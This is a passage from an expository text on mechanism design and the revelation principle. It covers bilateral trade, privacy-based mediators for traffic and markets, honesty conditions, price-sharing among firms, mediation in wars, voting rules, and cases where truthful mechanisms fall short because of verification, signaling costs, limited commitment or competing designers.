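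The theorem doesn't cover every sale. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, and nobody has a reason to lie. Manea and Maskin (2022), in *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms*, find that a mediator can sometimes help by damaging the object. Suppose the seller's value is 0.4 or 3 and the buyer's is 1 or 4, with all combinations equally likely. The best unsubsidized rule blocks one in six sales between a seller with a value of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 1. If the mediator can first make the object worthless to the seller who values it at 0.4, without reducing its value to anyone else, that seller has less reason to claim a high value, and every worthwhile sale can go ahead. In one of their examples, the object is a private plane, and the mediator can remove a navigation device that works only in the seller's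 region without affecting the buyer.

Relaxing the theorem's other conditions can also make efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy, but some traders expect to lose by taking part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that trade can be efficient when the value people place on the object depends on how much money they have. Čopič and Ponsatí instead consider stricter conditions, under which honesty must be best for every combination of values, neither trader may ever lose and the budget must balance. They find that the mediator can then do little more than post a price, possibly one picked at random.

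If values are correlated, side bets can make efficient trade possible, but someone has to take the other side of each bet. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, explain that if another player collects whenever someone's report looks false, that player has a reason to lie to make it look false. With three or more players, a mediator can usually design the bets to avoid this, provided that no player has more possible types than the others have combinations of types.

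### Making each report matter less

Many mediators can't use money. A navigation app, for example, doesn't charge drivers for the delays they cause. It could ask drivers for their destinations, compute an equilibrium and tell them which routes to take. If everyone were honest, nobody would gain by choosing another route. But a driver might gain by giving a false destination. Although one driver adds almost nothing to traffic, a single changed report could make the app switch to a very different equilibrium and reroute thousands of others.

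Kearns and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed in 2006 to protect people whose data go into a calculation. A randomized procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) ∈ *B*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*t*ᵢ′, *t*₋ᵢ) ∈ *B*] + δ

for every player *i*, every pair of reports *t*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ′, every list of the others' reports *t*₋ᵢ and every set of results *B*. In other words, when one player changes their report, no result becomes much more likely. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no probability can rise by more than about 10.5 percent. Warner's dice survey also fits the definition. A respondent with the sensitive trait answers "yes" with probability 2/3 and one without it with probability 1/3, so *e*^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69.

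Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar observed in 2007 that this guarantee already limits the gain from lying if the procedure makes a single public decision. But it also limits the loss from lying, so players have little reason to be honest either. Later researchers made honesty strictly better than lying by adding payments, or by punishing false reports.

A navigation app can't meet this standard, because a driver's route has to depend on that driver's destination. Kearns and colleagues therefore use joint differential privacy, which applies the formula only to what the mediator tells everyone except player *i*. A driver's report can then affect their own advice as much as necessary, but it can barely affect the advice other drivers get.

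### Why a lie gains almost nothing

Suppose the mediator's procedure is jointly private and, with probability at least 1 − β, recommends an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than η by taking a different action. Let payoffs lie between 0 and *U*. Kearns and colleagues prove that no player can then gain more than

η + *U*(ε + δ + β)

by lying, disobeying or both, if the others are honest and obedient. The proof compares honesty with the best that any liar could do.

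1. When the recommendations form an approximate equilibrium, an honest and obedient player gets within η of the best possible response to the others' actions.
2. If the player lies instead, privacy ensures that the others' actions follow nearly the same probabilities as before. The best possible response to them is therefore worth at most *U*(ε + δ) more on average.
3. Whatever a liar does after receiving the mediator's advice, it can't be better than the best possible response.
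4. The recommendations fail to form an approximate equilibrium with probability at most β, which adds at most *U*β.

The third step covers double deviations because it allows the liar to use the advice in any way. Suppose a trip takes at most 60 minutes, η is half a minute, ε is 0.01, and δ and β are both 0.001. A driver can then save at most 0.5 + 60 × 0.012 = 1.22 minutes by lying, ignoring the advice, or both. Honesty and obedience therefore form an approximate ex post equilibrium. Opting out counts as another possible report, so a driver also can't gain much by refusing to use the app.

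To find such recommendations, the mediator simulates the traffic before anyone sets out. It keeps a count of the drivers on each road and adds random noise to every count. The simulated drivers take turns, and each switches routes only if the saving, estimated from the noisy counts, is big enough. The mediator then tells each driver the route they end up with in the simulation. One driver's report can affect the others' routes only through the noisy counts, and the noise largely hides the report's effect.

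The method needs a large game, where no player's action affects anyone else's payoff by much. After a simulated driver has found a good route, many others must move before switching again is worthwhile, so each driver changes the counts only a limited number of times, and moderate noise can hide those changes. More noise would reduce ε but make the equilibrium less exact, so the mediator must balance the two. If a player's largest possible effect on others shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of players *n* grows, the remaining gain from deviating shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^¼, so sixteen times as many drivers would cut it by about half.

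Kearns and colleagues also show that a small gain from lying can remain however carefully the mediator chooses an equilibrium. In their example, one player wants to visit either the beach or the mountains and slightly prefers to avoid a second player, who wants to follow. In the only exact equilibrium, both go where the first player wants. The first player can therefore gain a little by naming the wrong place, so that the mediator sends the second player there.

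### Weak and strong mediators

Kearns and colleagues call an advisory mediator weak if players can lie to it and strong if it can verify the types of those who opt in. A strong mediator might be an organ donation clearinghouse that tests blood types, or a clearinghouse for financial firms that face legal penalties for misrepresenting themselves.

Verification allows the mediator to recommend a correlated equilibrium, in which the advice a player receives may reveal something about what others will do. If a weak mediator did this, players could gain from double deviations even with perfect privacy. Suppose player 2 gets 1/2 for going to the beach instead of the mountains. A sociable player 2 also gets 1 for going to the same place as player 1, and an unsociable one gets 1 for going to the other place. The mediator sends player 1 to either place with equal probability. It sends a player 2 who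 reports being sociable to the beach, and one who reports being unsociable wherever player 1 isn't going.

Player 2's report has no effect on player 1's advice, so privacy is perfect. But a sociable player 2 gets only 1 on average by being honest and obedient. This player can always meet player 1, and get 1.25, by claiming to be unsociable and doing the opposite of what the mediator recommends. The weak mediators in these results avoid the problem by recommending an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing their action even if they knew what the others were going to do.

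The results cover different kinds of large game:

| Kind of large game | Mediator | Equilibrium it recommends | Gain from deviating shrinks roughly like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large game | Strong | Correlated | 1/*n*^¼ |
| Congestion games, such as choosing routes | Weak | Nash | 1/*n*^¼ |
| Aggregative games, such as investing | Weak | Nash | 1/*n*^⅓ |

*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) proves the result for aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and a few totals, such as the number of buyers minus the number of sellers of each stock. Its mediator can also choose among equilibria. If the designer wants to maximize some weighted sum of the players' actions, the mediator finds an equilibrium that is nearly as good as the best one. The mediators of Kearns and colleagues recommend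 an equilibrium but don't let the designer choose which, so the players may end up with a poor one.

The running time of Cummings and colleagues' method grows only polynomially with the number of players but exponentially with the number of totals, so the method suits a market with a few stocks better than one with hundreds. When Kearns and colleagues published their results in 2015, they didn't know whether weak mediators could achieve the same for every large game. Even if such mediators exist, computing their advice could take too long, because researchers know of no efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium in every kind of game.

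## Recognising games where reports cannot be made useful

In some games, no rule that uses the players' reports can keep them honest, even with noise, payments or confidential advice. A designer can quickly check for this before spending time looking for a rule, by writing down the honesty conditions of two types and adding them together.

### Adding two honesty conditions

Suppose a player of type *t* gets outcome *x* by telling the truth, and a player of type *t*′ gets outcome *y*. Neither type gains by imitating the other if

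*u*(*x*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*y*, *t*) and *u*(*y*, *t*′) ≥ *u*(*x*, *t*′).

Adding these and rearranging gives

*u*(*x*, *t*) − *u*(*y*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *t*′) − *u*(*y*, *t*′).

In other words, the type that gets *x* must value it, relative to *y*, at least as much as the other type does. If chance or the other players' reports also affect the outcome, *x* and *y* are lotteries and *u* is an expected payoff. (This assumes that types are independent, so that both types expect the same reports from others.)

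Payments cancel when the two honesty conditions are added. If one report costs 40 and the other is free, the 40 enters the two conditions with opposite signs. So if a rule fails this test, no payment can remove the incentive to lie.

### Two claimants who both want more

Two farmers share 100 tonnes of water. Each privately knows whether a tonne is worth 3 to them, because their need is great, or only 1. The mediator would like to send more water where it is worth more, and gives each farmer the following share:

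| Farmer's report | Other farmer reports great need | Other farmer reports little need |
|---|---|---|
| Great need | 50 | 70 |
| Little need | 30 | 50 |

Claiming great need brings 20 extra tonnes whatever the other farmer says. These are worth 60 to a farmer in great need and 20 to one with little need, so the rule passes the test. But a farmer with little need still gains 20 by lying. A mediator who can charge money could ask 40 for the larger share, which only a farmer in great need would pay. (Payments may need a subsidy in other games, as in the sale between one buyer and one seller.)

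A mediator who can't charge has no such remedy. Both types want more water, so both will choose whichever report brings more on average. To keep them honest, the mediator must offer the same average share after either report, so a farmer in great need gets no more water on average than anyone else. No way of combining the reports lets the mediator direct water to where it is worth more.

The mediator can do better if the types have different preferences. Suppose each farmer can have 50 tonnes now or 60 next month, when the reservoir is fuller. A farmer whose crops are dying chooses 50 now and one whose crops can wait chooses 60 later, so both report honestly without payment. The peace plan also relied on a difference between types, since a weak contestant had more to fear from war than a strong one.

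Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a mediator can help. The biased expert who wants every action to be higher by *b* passes the test, because an expert who has seen a higher number always values a higher action more. But *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* notes that even the best mediator can't help once *b* reaches 1/2.

### Players who respond to one another

When the players themselves choose actions, the mediator can reward a report with information. Dai and Merotto work out when this is enough. In their games, player *i* chooses a number *a*ᵢ, such as a price, and the payoff is

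*u*ᵢ = (α + φ*t*ᵢ + ρ*A* − ½*a*ᵢ)*a*ᵢ + (β + ψ*t*ᵢ)*A*,

plus a term that depends only on the player's own type. Here *A* is the sum of the other players' actions. The best action is α + φ*t*ᵢ + ρ*A*, so φ measures how a player's type affects the action they want to take. The number ρ is positive, which means that players want to act higher when others do, but it is below 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of players, so these responses don't feed on each other without limit. The number ψ measures how a player's type changes the direct benefit or harm from the others' actions.

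If the others raise their total action by one unit, a player whose type is one unit higher gains ρφ + ψ more than a player of the lower type. The term ρφ arises because players adjust their own actions, and ψ is the direct effect. Preferences have aligned differences if φ(ρφ + ψ) is zero or positive, and misaligned differences if it is negative. When differences are aligned, the types that want to take higher actions value higher actions by others at least as much as the other types do.

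A report affects both the others' average action and what the player learns. The value of what the player learns depends on the report but not on the true type, so it cancels in the sum of two honesty conditions, as a payment would. The sum is

(ρφ + ψ)(*t* − *t*′)(*Ā*(*t*) − *Ā*(*t*′)) ≥ 0,

where *Ā*(*t*) is the total action a player can expect from the others after reporting *t*.

Obedience adds a second requirement. Suppose φ is positive, so that higher types choose higher actions. If the mediator's advice reflects a player's report, the others will on average expect higher actions from a higher type and raise their own. But if differences are misaligned, ρφ + ψ is negative, and honesty requires that a higher report not raise the others' actions. Both requirements can hold only if the report leaves the others' expected action unchanged. Dai and Merotto prove that the players then behave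 exactly as they would without a mediator.

This gives their first theorem, that informative communication is impossible for every prior if and only if differences are misaligned. Paying players according to their reports wouldn't change this.

If differences are aligned, the prior matters. Let *G* be the amount by which a player of average type would gain, without communication, if the others' total action rose by one unit. The second theorem states that informative communication is then possible if and only if

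|average type − extreme type| > |*G*| / [ρ|φ| / (2(1 − ρ(*n* − 1))) + |ρφ + ψ|].

The extreme type is the lowest type if φ*G* is zero or positive, and the highest if φ*G* is negative. This type has the least to gain by manipulating the others, so it is the easiest to keep honest. A larger *G* makes lying more tempting for every type, so the extreme type must be farther from the average.

### Firms that know only their own costs

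Suppose two firms sell similar products. Each firm's sales equal a fixed number, minus half its own price, plus a quarter of its rival's price. If each firm privately knows its own unit cost, φ is 1/2, ρ is 1/4 and ψ is −1/4, so ρφ + ψ is −1/8. Differences are misaligned, and no mediator can get the firms to share anything useful.

A firm with low costs gains more from a high rival price than a firm with high costs does. When the rival charges 4 more, a firm that keeps its own price fixed sells one extra unit. That unit earns 50 for a low-cost firm with a margin of 50, but only 20 for a high-cost firm with a margin of 20. A rival who learned that the firm had high costs would expect it to charge a high price, and would raise its own price in response, so a firm with low costs would claim to have high ones.

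### Firms that know only their own demand

Now suppose both firms have a unit cost of 40 and each privately knows its own demand, the number of units it would sell if both prices were zero. A firm with higher demand wants to charge more and also earns more from each extra customer. Here φ is 1, ψ is 0 and ρφ + ψ is 1/4, so differences are aligned.

If average demand is 50, the second theorem allows informative communication only if the lowest possible demand is below 18. It must also be at least 10 here, or a firm might have to price below cost. If every firm's demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 90, a mediator can help. If demand then rises by 20 for every firm, the average becomes 70 and the lowest possible demand becomes 30, which is above the new limit of 22. Stronger demand widens the firms' margins and gives them more reason to push up rival prices, but it gives the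 mediator no extra information with which to reward honesty. Dai and Merotto find that lower costs, closer competition between products and more rivals also make communication harder in this market.

A cutoff mechanism shows that communication is possible when the condition holds. Each firm reports only whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If every report is low, the mediator usually announces this publicly. If any report is high, it always makes the other announcement. A firm that reports high therefore knows in advance which announcement it will hear, so only a firm that reports low can learn something about its rivals from the announcement.

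With demand between 10 and 90, the paper's formulas give a cutoff of about 19.6 if the mediator always announces when both reports are low. A firm that reports low learns whether its rival will charge about 46 or about 98 on average, and can set its own price accordingly. But a low report also reduces the rival's expected price from 93.5 to 92.0. The table compares these two effects for three firms.

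| Firm's demand | Expected profit from a low report | Expected profit from a high report | Expected profit without a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.2 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 19.6 (the cutoff) | 264.0 | 264.0 | 263.0 |
| 50 | 1,412.9 | 1,424.7 | 1,422.2 |

For the firm at the cutoff, the information is worth about 9, the same amount it loses from the lower rival price. A firm with less demand sells too little for the rival's price to matter much, so it does better by truthfully reporting low. A firm with more demand does better by truthfully reporting high, which gives up the information but keeps the rival's price high.

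### What firms gain from a mediator

Every firm in the table does better with the mediator than without it. Dai and Merotto prove more generally that, in their model, honest communication never hurts any type of player, and that if it helps one type of a player, it helps all of that player's types. A firm could always choose its report at random, making each report as often as honest firms do. Its rivals' expected price would then be the same as without a mediator, and any information the firm received could only help it. Since the firm chooses to report honestly, honesty must be at least as good for it as reporting at random.

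Full disclosure would bring the firms the highest total profit, but the mediator can't achieve it by relying on their reports. A firm would learn as much about its rivals by lying as by telling the truth, so it would consider only how its report affected its rivals' prices. The mediator has to withhold some information so that it can use that information to reward a low report.

With private costs, by contrast, firms gain nothing from disclosure. Even a mediator who could inspect their accounts couldn't raise their total profit above what they earn without communicating.

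Product quality, which raises both demand and costs, can fall in between. Suppose that in the two-firm market, a one-unit rise in quality raises demand by *w* and unit cost by 1 − *w*. If *w* is between 1/11 and 1/3, the firms would gain by agreeing, before they learn their own quality, to share their data. But once they know their quality, no mediator can get them to report it truthfully.

### Rent-setting software and similar services

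These results bear on price-recommendation services such as RealPage's rent-setting software, over which the US Department of Justice brought a case in 2024. Dai and Merotto mention similar services for gasoline stations and hotels. In this model, a service that depends on unverified reports can raise profits only if its clients have the right kind of private information and that information varies enough. A regulator might therefore be wrong to expect every such service to help its clients earn more at customers' expense.

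The limits don't apply to a service that takes data straight from its clients' records, since clients then can't lie, or to one that sets prices on its clients' behalf. The model also covers only one way for firms to gain. In the example, the average price is 93.3 with or without the mediator, and profits rise because each firm's price fits its rival's better. The theorems don't rule out another way, in which firms use a service to agree on higher prices and punish those who undercut them.

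Excluding some firms from a service can end honest communication among the rest. With fewer participants, the mediator has less information to offer in return for a low report, but each remaining firm is just as tempted to influence the others. Dai and Merotto studied this because of an Australian case in which one of five major gasoline retailers left a price-sharing platform that the others kept using.

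### Secret costs and secret strength in war

In international disputes, whether a mediator can help depends on what private information the countries have. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines disputes in which each country's cost of fighting is private. In one of its examples, the first country proposes how to divide a territory, and the second accepts or goes to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and the first country would win a war with probability 0.4. War would cost the first country 10. It would cost the second 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only the second knows which.

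The second country can therefore expect either 50 or 10 from war. If the first country offers 50, the second accepts in both cases. If it offers 10, the second accepts only if its cost of war is high, but the first country then keeps 90. The first country expects ½ × 90 + ½ × 30 = 60 from the lower offer and 50 from the higher one, so it makes the lower offer, and half of all disputes end in war.

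A mediator who asks the second country for its cost can't improve on this. A high-cost country gets 10 if the first country learns the truth and 50 if the first country believes the cost is low, so it lies. Adding noise to the mediator's message doesn't help. The first country makes the generous offer only if it thinks the chance of a high cost is at most a third, so the message that leads to that offer must go to low-cost countries more often than to high-cost ones. A high-cost country would then claim a low cost to receive that message more often.

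Fey and Ramsay prove a general version. If the costs of war are the only private information and each country can always choose war over a settlement, a mediator whose only information comes from the two sides can achieve nothing that they couldn't achieve by talking directly. This holds whether the mediator is neutral, biased or determined to have peace. The result doesn't apply to a mediator with its own sources, which doesn't need honest reports. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, for instance, the American envoy Robert Gates brought both governments evidence from US intelligence and war games about the likely consequences of fighting.

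The peace plans of Hörner and colleagues don't contradict this, because in their model each country's private information is its strength. What a country can expect from war depends on its opponent's strength, so learning that strength can give it a reason to reject a settlement, and the mediator helps by keeping it confidential. Learning the opponent's cost of fighting gives no such reason, because that cost doesn't affect what the country can expect from war.

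In the territorial dispute where a strong country expects 60 from fighting a weak one, a mediator reduced the risk of war to 10 percent. If the countries instead meet once without the mediator, announce their strength to each other at the same time and let a public lottery decide whether the talks continue, a strong country that hears its opponent is weak insists on 60. To discourage weak countries from claiming to be strong, talks between two strong countries must then fail five times out of six instead of five times out of eight, which raises the risk of war to 13.3 percent. The mediator has no advantage if no more than a third of countries are strong, because the best plan then doesn't require keeping any information from the countries.

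Evidence from actual disputes partly supports Fey and Ramsay. They reanalyzed data on 688 crises that began between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation made this more likely. They also cite estimates by Savun, who measured mediators' knowledge by their embassies, trade and alliances in the disputing countries. The predicted chance of success was 1.4 percent for mediators with no independent information and 39.7 percent for the best informed. But trade and alliances give a mediator influence as well as knowledge, so information may not explain the whole difference.

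### Voting on three or more options

Voters, unlike the farmers who all wanted more water, often rank the outcomes differently, so their reports can be useful. But the strictest standard of honesty, that it is a dominant strategy for everyone, is still hard to meet. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, and there are at least three possible winners that voters may rank in any order, the rule meets this standard only if one voter always decides the result.

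Suppose a committee of three uses the Borda count to choose a site for a library. Each member ranks four sites, which receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Ana prefers the station, then the market, the park and the harbor. The other two agree with her except that they put the market first and the station second.

| Site | Points if Ana is honest | Points if Ana ranks the market last |
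|---|---|---|
| Market | 8 | 6 |
| Station | 7 | 7 |
| Park | 3 | 4 |
| Harbor | 0 | 1 |

If Ana ranks the options honestly, the market wins. If she moves the market from second place to last and leaves the rest in order, her favorite, the station, wins by a point. But if another member moved the station from second place to last, it would drop to 5 points and the market would win with 6. Ana's best ranking depends on what the others submit, so she has no dominant strategy under the Borda count.

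A designer can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its first preference makes honesty a dominant strategy, though the result depends on luck. Payments also work if voters can express their preferences in money, as when choosing where to put a bus stop. The designer can also accept rules under which honesty is best only on average, given the prior.

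Sometimes the question restricts how people can rank the options. If three people share an office and each wants the temperature as close as possible to their own ideal, the mediator can ask for their ideals and choose the middle one. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the mediator sets the office to 20. The person who wants 23 can't make it warmer by claiming to want 30, because the middle report is still 20, and a claim below 20 would make it colder.

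## Checking that truthful mechanisms are enough

A designer who finds that no honest rule reaches a goal can stop looking only if the revelation principle holds. Its proof, in which a mediator sends each player's old message on their behalf, assumes that every player could have sent every message, at no cost, to a single mediator who keeps its word, and that players care only about their expected payoffs. If any of these assumptions is false, some other mechanism may achieve what no honest direct mechanism can. (The designer must also know the prior and, as Whitmeyer stresses, expect the players to choose the equilibrium she likes best, which are separate problems.)

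### Lies that only some types can tell

In the earlier subsidy example, small firms can pass for medium-sized ones but not for large ones. To keep the subsidy from small firms, the government pays every firm that claims to be large and lets medium-sized firms lie. Green and Laffont (1986) first studied this problem in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, using an example with the same structure.

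The proof fails when the mediator translates reports. To copy the old mechanism, the mediator must turn the report "medium-sized" into the old message "large". If a small firm reports being medium-sized, the mediator then sends "large" on its behalf, a message the firm could never have sent itself.

Green and Laffont's nested range condition prevents this. Let *M*(*t*) be the set of types that a player of type *t* can claim to be. The condition is that

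if *t*′ is in *M*(*t*), then *M*(*t*′) is contained in *M*(*t*).

Arrival times satisfy this condition if people can pretend to have arrived later than they did but not earlier. Someone who arrives at nine can claim to have arrived at ten, or at any later time that someone who arrived at ten could claim. The mediator therefore never gives a liar access to a message they couldn't already send.

If the condition fails, the designer can ask for the claim and the evidence separately. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, shows that the revelation principle holds again if the mechanism specifies both an outcome and the evidence a player must present. Each firm first states its size in words, which any firm can do. The government then asks firms that say they are medium-sized for a large firm's documents. Medium-sized firms can produce these documents and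 small firms can't, so no firm gains by misstating its size. If the government can't stop firms from presenting other documents, it must deter this with an outcome that is bad for every type, such as a heavy fine.

Payments are another remedy. In Green and Laffont's example, which Strausz restates with numbers, the type that corresponds to a small firm gets 10 from the outcome meant for it and 15 from the other. The government could pay 5 to every firm that reports being small. Small firms would then have no reason to lie, and no other firm could collect the money, because no other firm can pass for small.

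### Reports that cost something to make

Often a player can tell a lie, but only at a price. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives the example of a buyer, Beth, who inspects crates of produce from a seller, Pam. Beth wants to accept fresh and decent crates and reject rotten ones. Pam gets 20 for every crate Beth accepts, and can use dyes and scents to change how a crate appears, at these costs:

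| True quality | To appear fresh | To appear decent | To appear rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If Beth accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam spends 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and profits by 10. Beth should therefore accept only crates that look fresh. Pam then spends 10 to disguise each decent crate as fresh, but leaves the rotten ones alone because disguising them as fresh would cost 30. Beth gets the crates she wants, but only because Pam misrepresents the decent ones. If Pam showed every crate as it was, Beth would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam would start disguising rotten ones as decent again.

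The honest rule fails because imitating a fresh crate costs a rotten one much more than the two smaller steps combined. Let *c*(*a*, *x*) be the cost for type *a* of appearing to be type *x*. If the designer can use payments, Kephart proves that honest mechanisms are enough when

*c*(*a*, *x*) ≤ *c*(*a*, *b*) + *c*(*b*, *x*)

for all types *a*, *b* and *x*. Here the direct disguise costs 30 and the two steps cost 10 each, so the condition fails. A violation does no harm if no chain of possible disguises leads from *b* back to *a*, because the designer can then pay *a* to be honest without tempting *b*. That is why paying small firms works in the subsidy example.

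Without payments, the condition is stricter. Whenever *b* can imitate *x*, imitating *b* must cost *a* at least as much as imitating *x*. Making a rotten crate look decent would have to cost 30 instead of 10.

These conditions guarantee that truthful mechanisms are enough whatever the players' payoffs are. A truthful mechanism may still work in a particular case when the conditions fail. For example, Beth could pay Pam 10 for every rotten crate that Pam shows undisguised. Pam would then earn 10 from a rotten crate whether or not she disguised it, and 20 from a decent one, but Beth would be paying for crates she doesn't want.

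Beth can also separate the report from the disguise. She asks Pam about the quality, which Pam can report for free, and if Pam says "decent", Beth tells her to make the crate look fresh. Pam has no reason to say "decent" about a rotten crate, because following the instruction would cost her 30. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) generally treats costly evidence this way. The evidence becomes an action the mediator recommends, as in Myerson's 1982 model, and the revelation principle applies to the free report.

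Kephart warns that this version of the principle does little to help the designer find a good mechanism, because it leaves open which disguise to request from each type. The rest of the calculation is easy once someone has specified the disguises, but the search can be very hard without them. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when only some lies are possible and the revelation principle fails, even if there are just two outcomes and all types have the same preferences.

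Some signals, such as years of education, aren't claims about a type. An employer may judge applicants by their education, but no number of years is the "honest" one for a talented applicant. For such cases, Kephart and Conitzer (2021) give conditions under which a designer can fix in advance which signal each type should send without ruling out any outcome that could otherwise be achieved.

### Reports that take work to compute

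A player may need a lot of computation to work out what to report, even if sending the report is free. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, illustrate this with a game in which a player is asked whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Standard game theory predicts that the player will always find the answer, however long the number is. Most people would decline once finding the answer took more effort than the extra dollar was worth.

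Halpern and Pass point out that the revelation principle no longer holds when such effort counts. For example, suppose a house buyer has a long survey report. The first page shows whether the house is worth more than 50 to the buyer, and the other pages show exactly how much it is worth. Reading those other pages takes effort worth 1. If the seller offers the house at 50, the buyer reads only the first page and answers yes or no.

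In the direct version, the seller asks for the buyer's exact value, but as in any fixed-price sale, the outcome depends only on whether that value is above the price. Once the buyer learns from the first page that it is, reading the rest to report honestly would cost 1 and gain nothing, so the buyer makes up a number. Every direct mechanism that produces the same sales at the same price has this problem. The seller should ask only for what the rule uses, in this case a yes or no. More generally, a designer can include the cost of working out each answer in the payoffs before checking whether players do best by reporting honestly.

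The effort needed to find or carry out a strategy can also help the designer. Halpern and Pass note that a designer can publish a recommended strategy that players can use without this effort, while any other strategy still requires it. Players may then follow the recommendation even though a slightly better strategy exists. This makes approximate honesty, like that of the navigation app's users, easier to defend.

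The revelation principle can also fail to apply when computing takes effort, because it starts from an equilibrium and there may not be one. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Halpern and Pass show that the game has no equilibrium if choosing at random takes more effort than always making the same move.

### A mediator who cannot commit

The proof also requires the mediator to keep applying the old rule after learning the players' true types. In the game with five actions and two states, suppose the receiver collects the sender's report without a mediator. If the receiver could commit to leaning towards the reported state, the sender would get 5 by being honest and 3 by lying. Without that commitment, a receiver who believes the report takes the extreme action for that state, so the sender lies.

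The receiver still does better in the equilibrium where the sender sometimes lies than by playing safe without information. The lies leave the receiver unsure of the state, and so willing to lean at least some of the time. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that when only one player reports, a designer without commitment can often still ask only for that player's type, but must allow for the player sometimes lying.

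*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) studies a designer facing one informed player. It restores truthful reporting by making what the designer learns part of the mechanism. In addition to the usual conditions, the designer's later choices must be optimal given what the mechanism has revealed.

In the five-action game, a mediator who passes on three fifths of the reports meets this condition, because the receiver is then just willing to lean towards the state named in the message. The receiver gets the same payoff as in the equilibrium with lies, and the sender gets far more.

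Mitusch and Strausz (2004) explain in *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment* why noise from a mediator works better than lies from the sender. A sender who only sometimes lies must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In this game, that requires the receiver to go all in most of the time, which is bad for the sender. When a mediator adds the noise, the sender only has to prefer the result of an honest report to that of a false one.

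Mitusch and Strausz prove that, in their model, a mediator helps if and only if the probability of a conflict of interest is positive but not too high. If this probability is low, the informed party reveals something even without a mediator, and more with one. If it is moderate, only a mediator can obtain any information, and if it is high, nobody can.

The first example is the crisis over weapons inspections in Iraq in early 1998. After direct talks between the United States and Iraq had failed, the United Nations secretary general, Kofi Annan, negotiated a deal in Baghdad. The United States had not committed itself to accepting the deal, and accepted it only after a two-day review. No one mediated a new stand-off later that year, and air strikes followed. The episode fits the model, but it is weak evidence for this explanation because so many other things influenced it.

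### Several designers at once

With several designers, players also know something about the rules the other designers have announced. In a direct mechanism, players report only their types, which don't include this information. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing, to three customers who would each pay up to 10. All three customers have the same type, so a direct mechanism amounts to a price. If both shops charge 10, either can win all the customers by charging slightly less, and competition drives the price to 0.

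Now suppose that each shop also asks the customers about the other shop. It charges 10 unless at least two customers report that the other shop has changed its rule, in which case it gives the product away. A shop that cuts its price to 9 then loses every customer. Honest reports are an equilibrium, because one customer can't change what the majority says. Both shops can therefore keep charging 10, which no pair of direct mechanisms allows. (All three customers would gain by lying together, but an equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who deviates alone.)

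A designer could add this market information to what players report. But one shop's rule may then refer to the other shop's rule, which refers back to the first, without end. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters solved this in 1999 by constructing "universal mechanisms", in which players can describe all such rules. They proved that every equilibrium outcome of competition between designers is also an equilibrium outcome when the designers use only universal mechanisms.

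Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) show in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that this result fails if designers can privately tell different players different things about their rules. For example, an auctioneer might reveal the minimum price to some bidders but not to others. A single designer who makes all the decisions gains nothing from these messages, but competing designers can gain in two ways.

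One reason for designers to tell players things privately is to protect themselves against competing designers. In one of the paper's examples, two designers have opposite interests, and the players can jointly hold one of them to her lowest possible payoff. If that designer privately tells one player how her rule works, the player's interests become the same as hers. The player then refuses to help hold her payoff down, so the designer is guaranteed more than that minimum.

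Designers can also use private messages to coordinate their decisions. Suppose a manufacturer tosses a coin to choose high or low output and tells each of two retailers a color. The first retailer's color is red or blue at random. The second retailer hears the same color if output is high and the other color if it is low. Neither color alone reveals the output, but a second manufacturer who learns both colors can work it out and match it. Attar and colleagues prove that such private messages can support outcomes that universal mechanisms cannot. They warn that manufacturers could use these messages to collude without an explicit agreement.

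Under their new revelation principle, each player reports an extended type, which consists of the player's own type and the private signals received from the other designers. If there are at least two players, honest reports of extended types can produce every equilibrium outcome. One round of messages is enough, even if the designers could have communicated with the players over many rounds.

### Players who do not maximize expected payoffs

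In the proof, the mediator sometimes has to choose a message at random because the player did so in the original mechanism. This makes no difference to players who maximize their expected payoff, since they value a lottery between two options at the average of the options' values. But many people judge risks differently. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, people distort probabilities when they evaluate a lottery, so mixing two equally good lotteries can produce a worse one.

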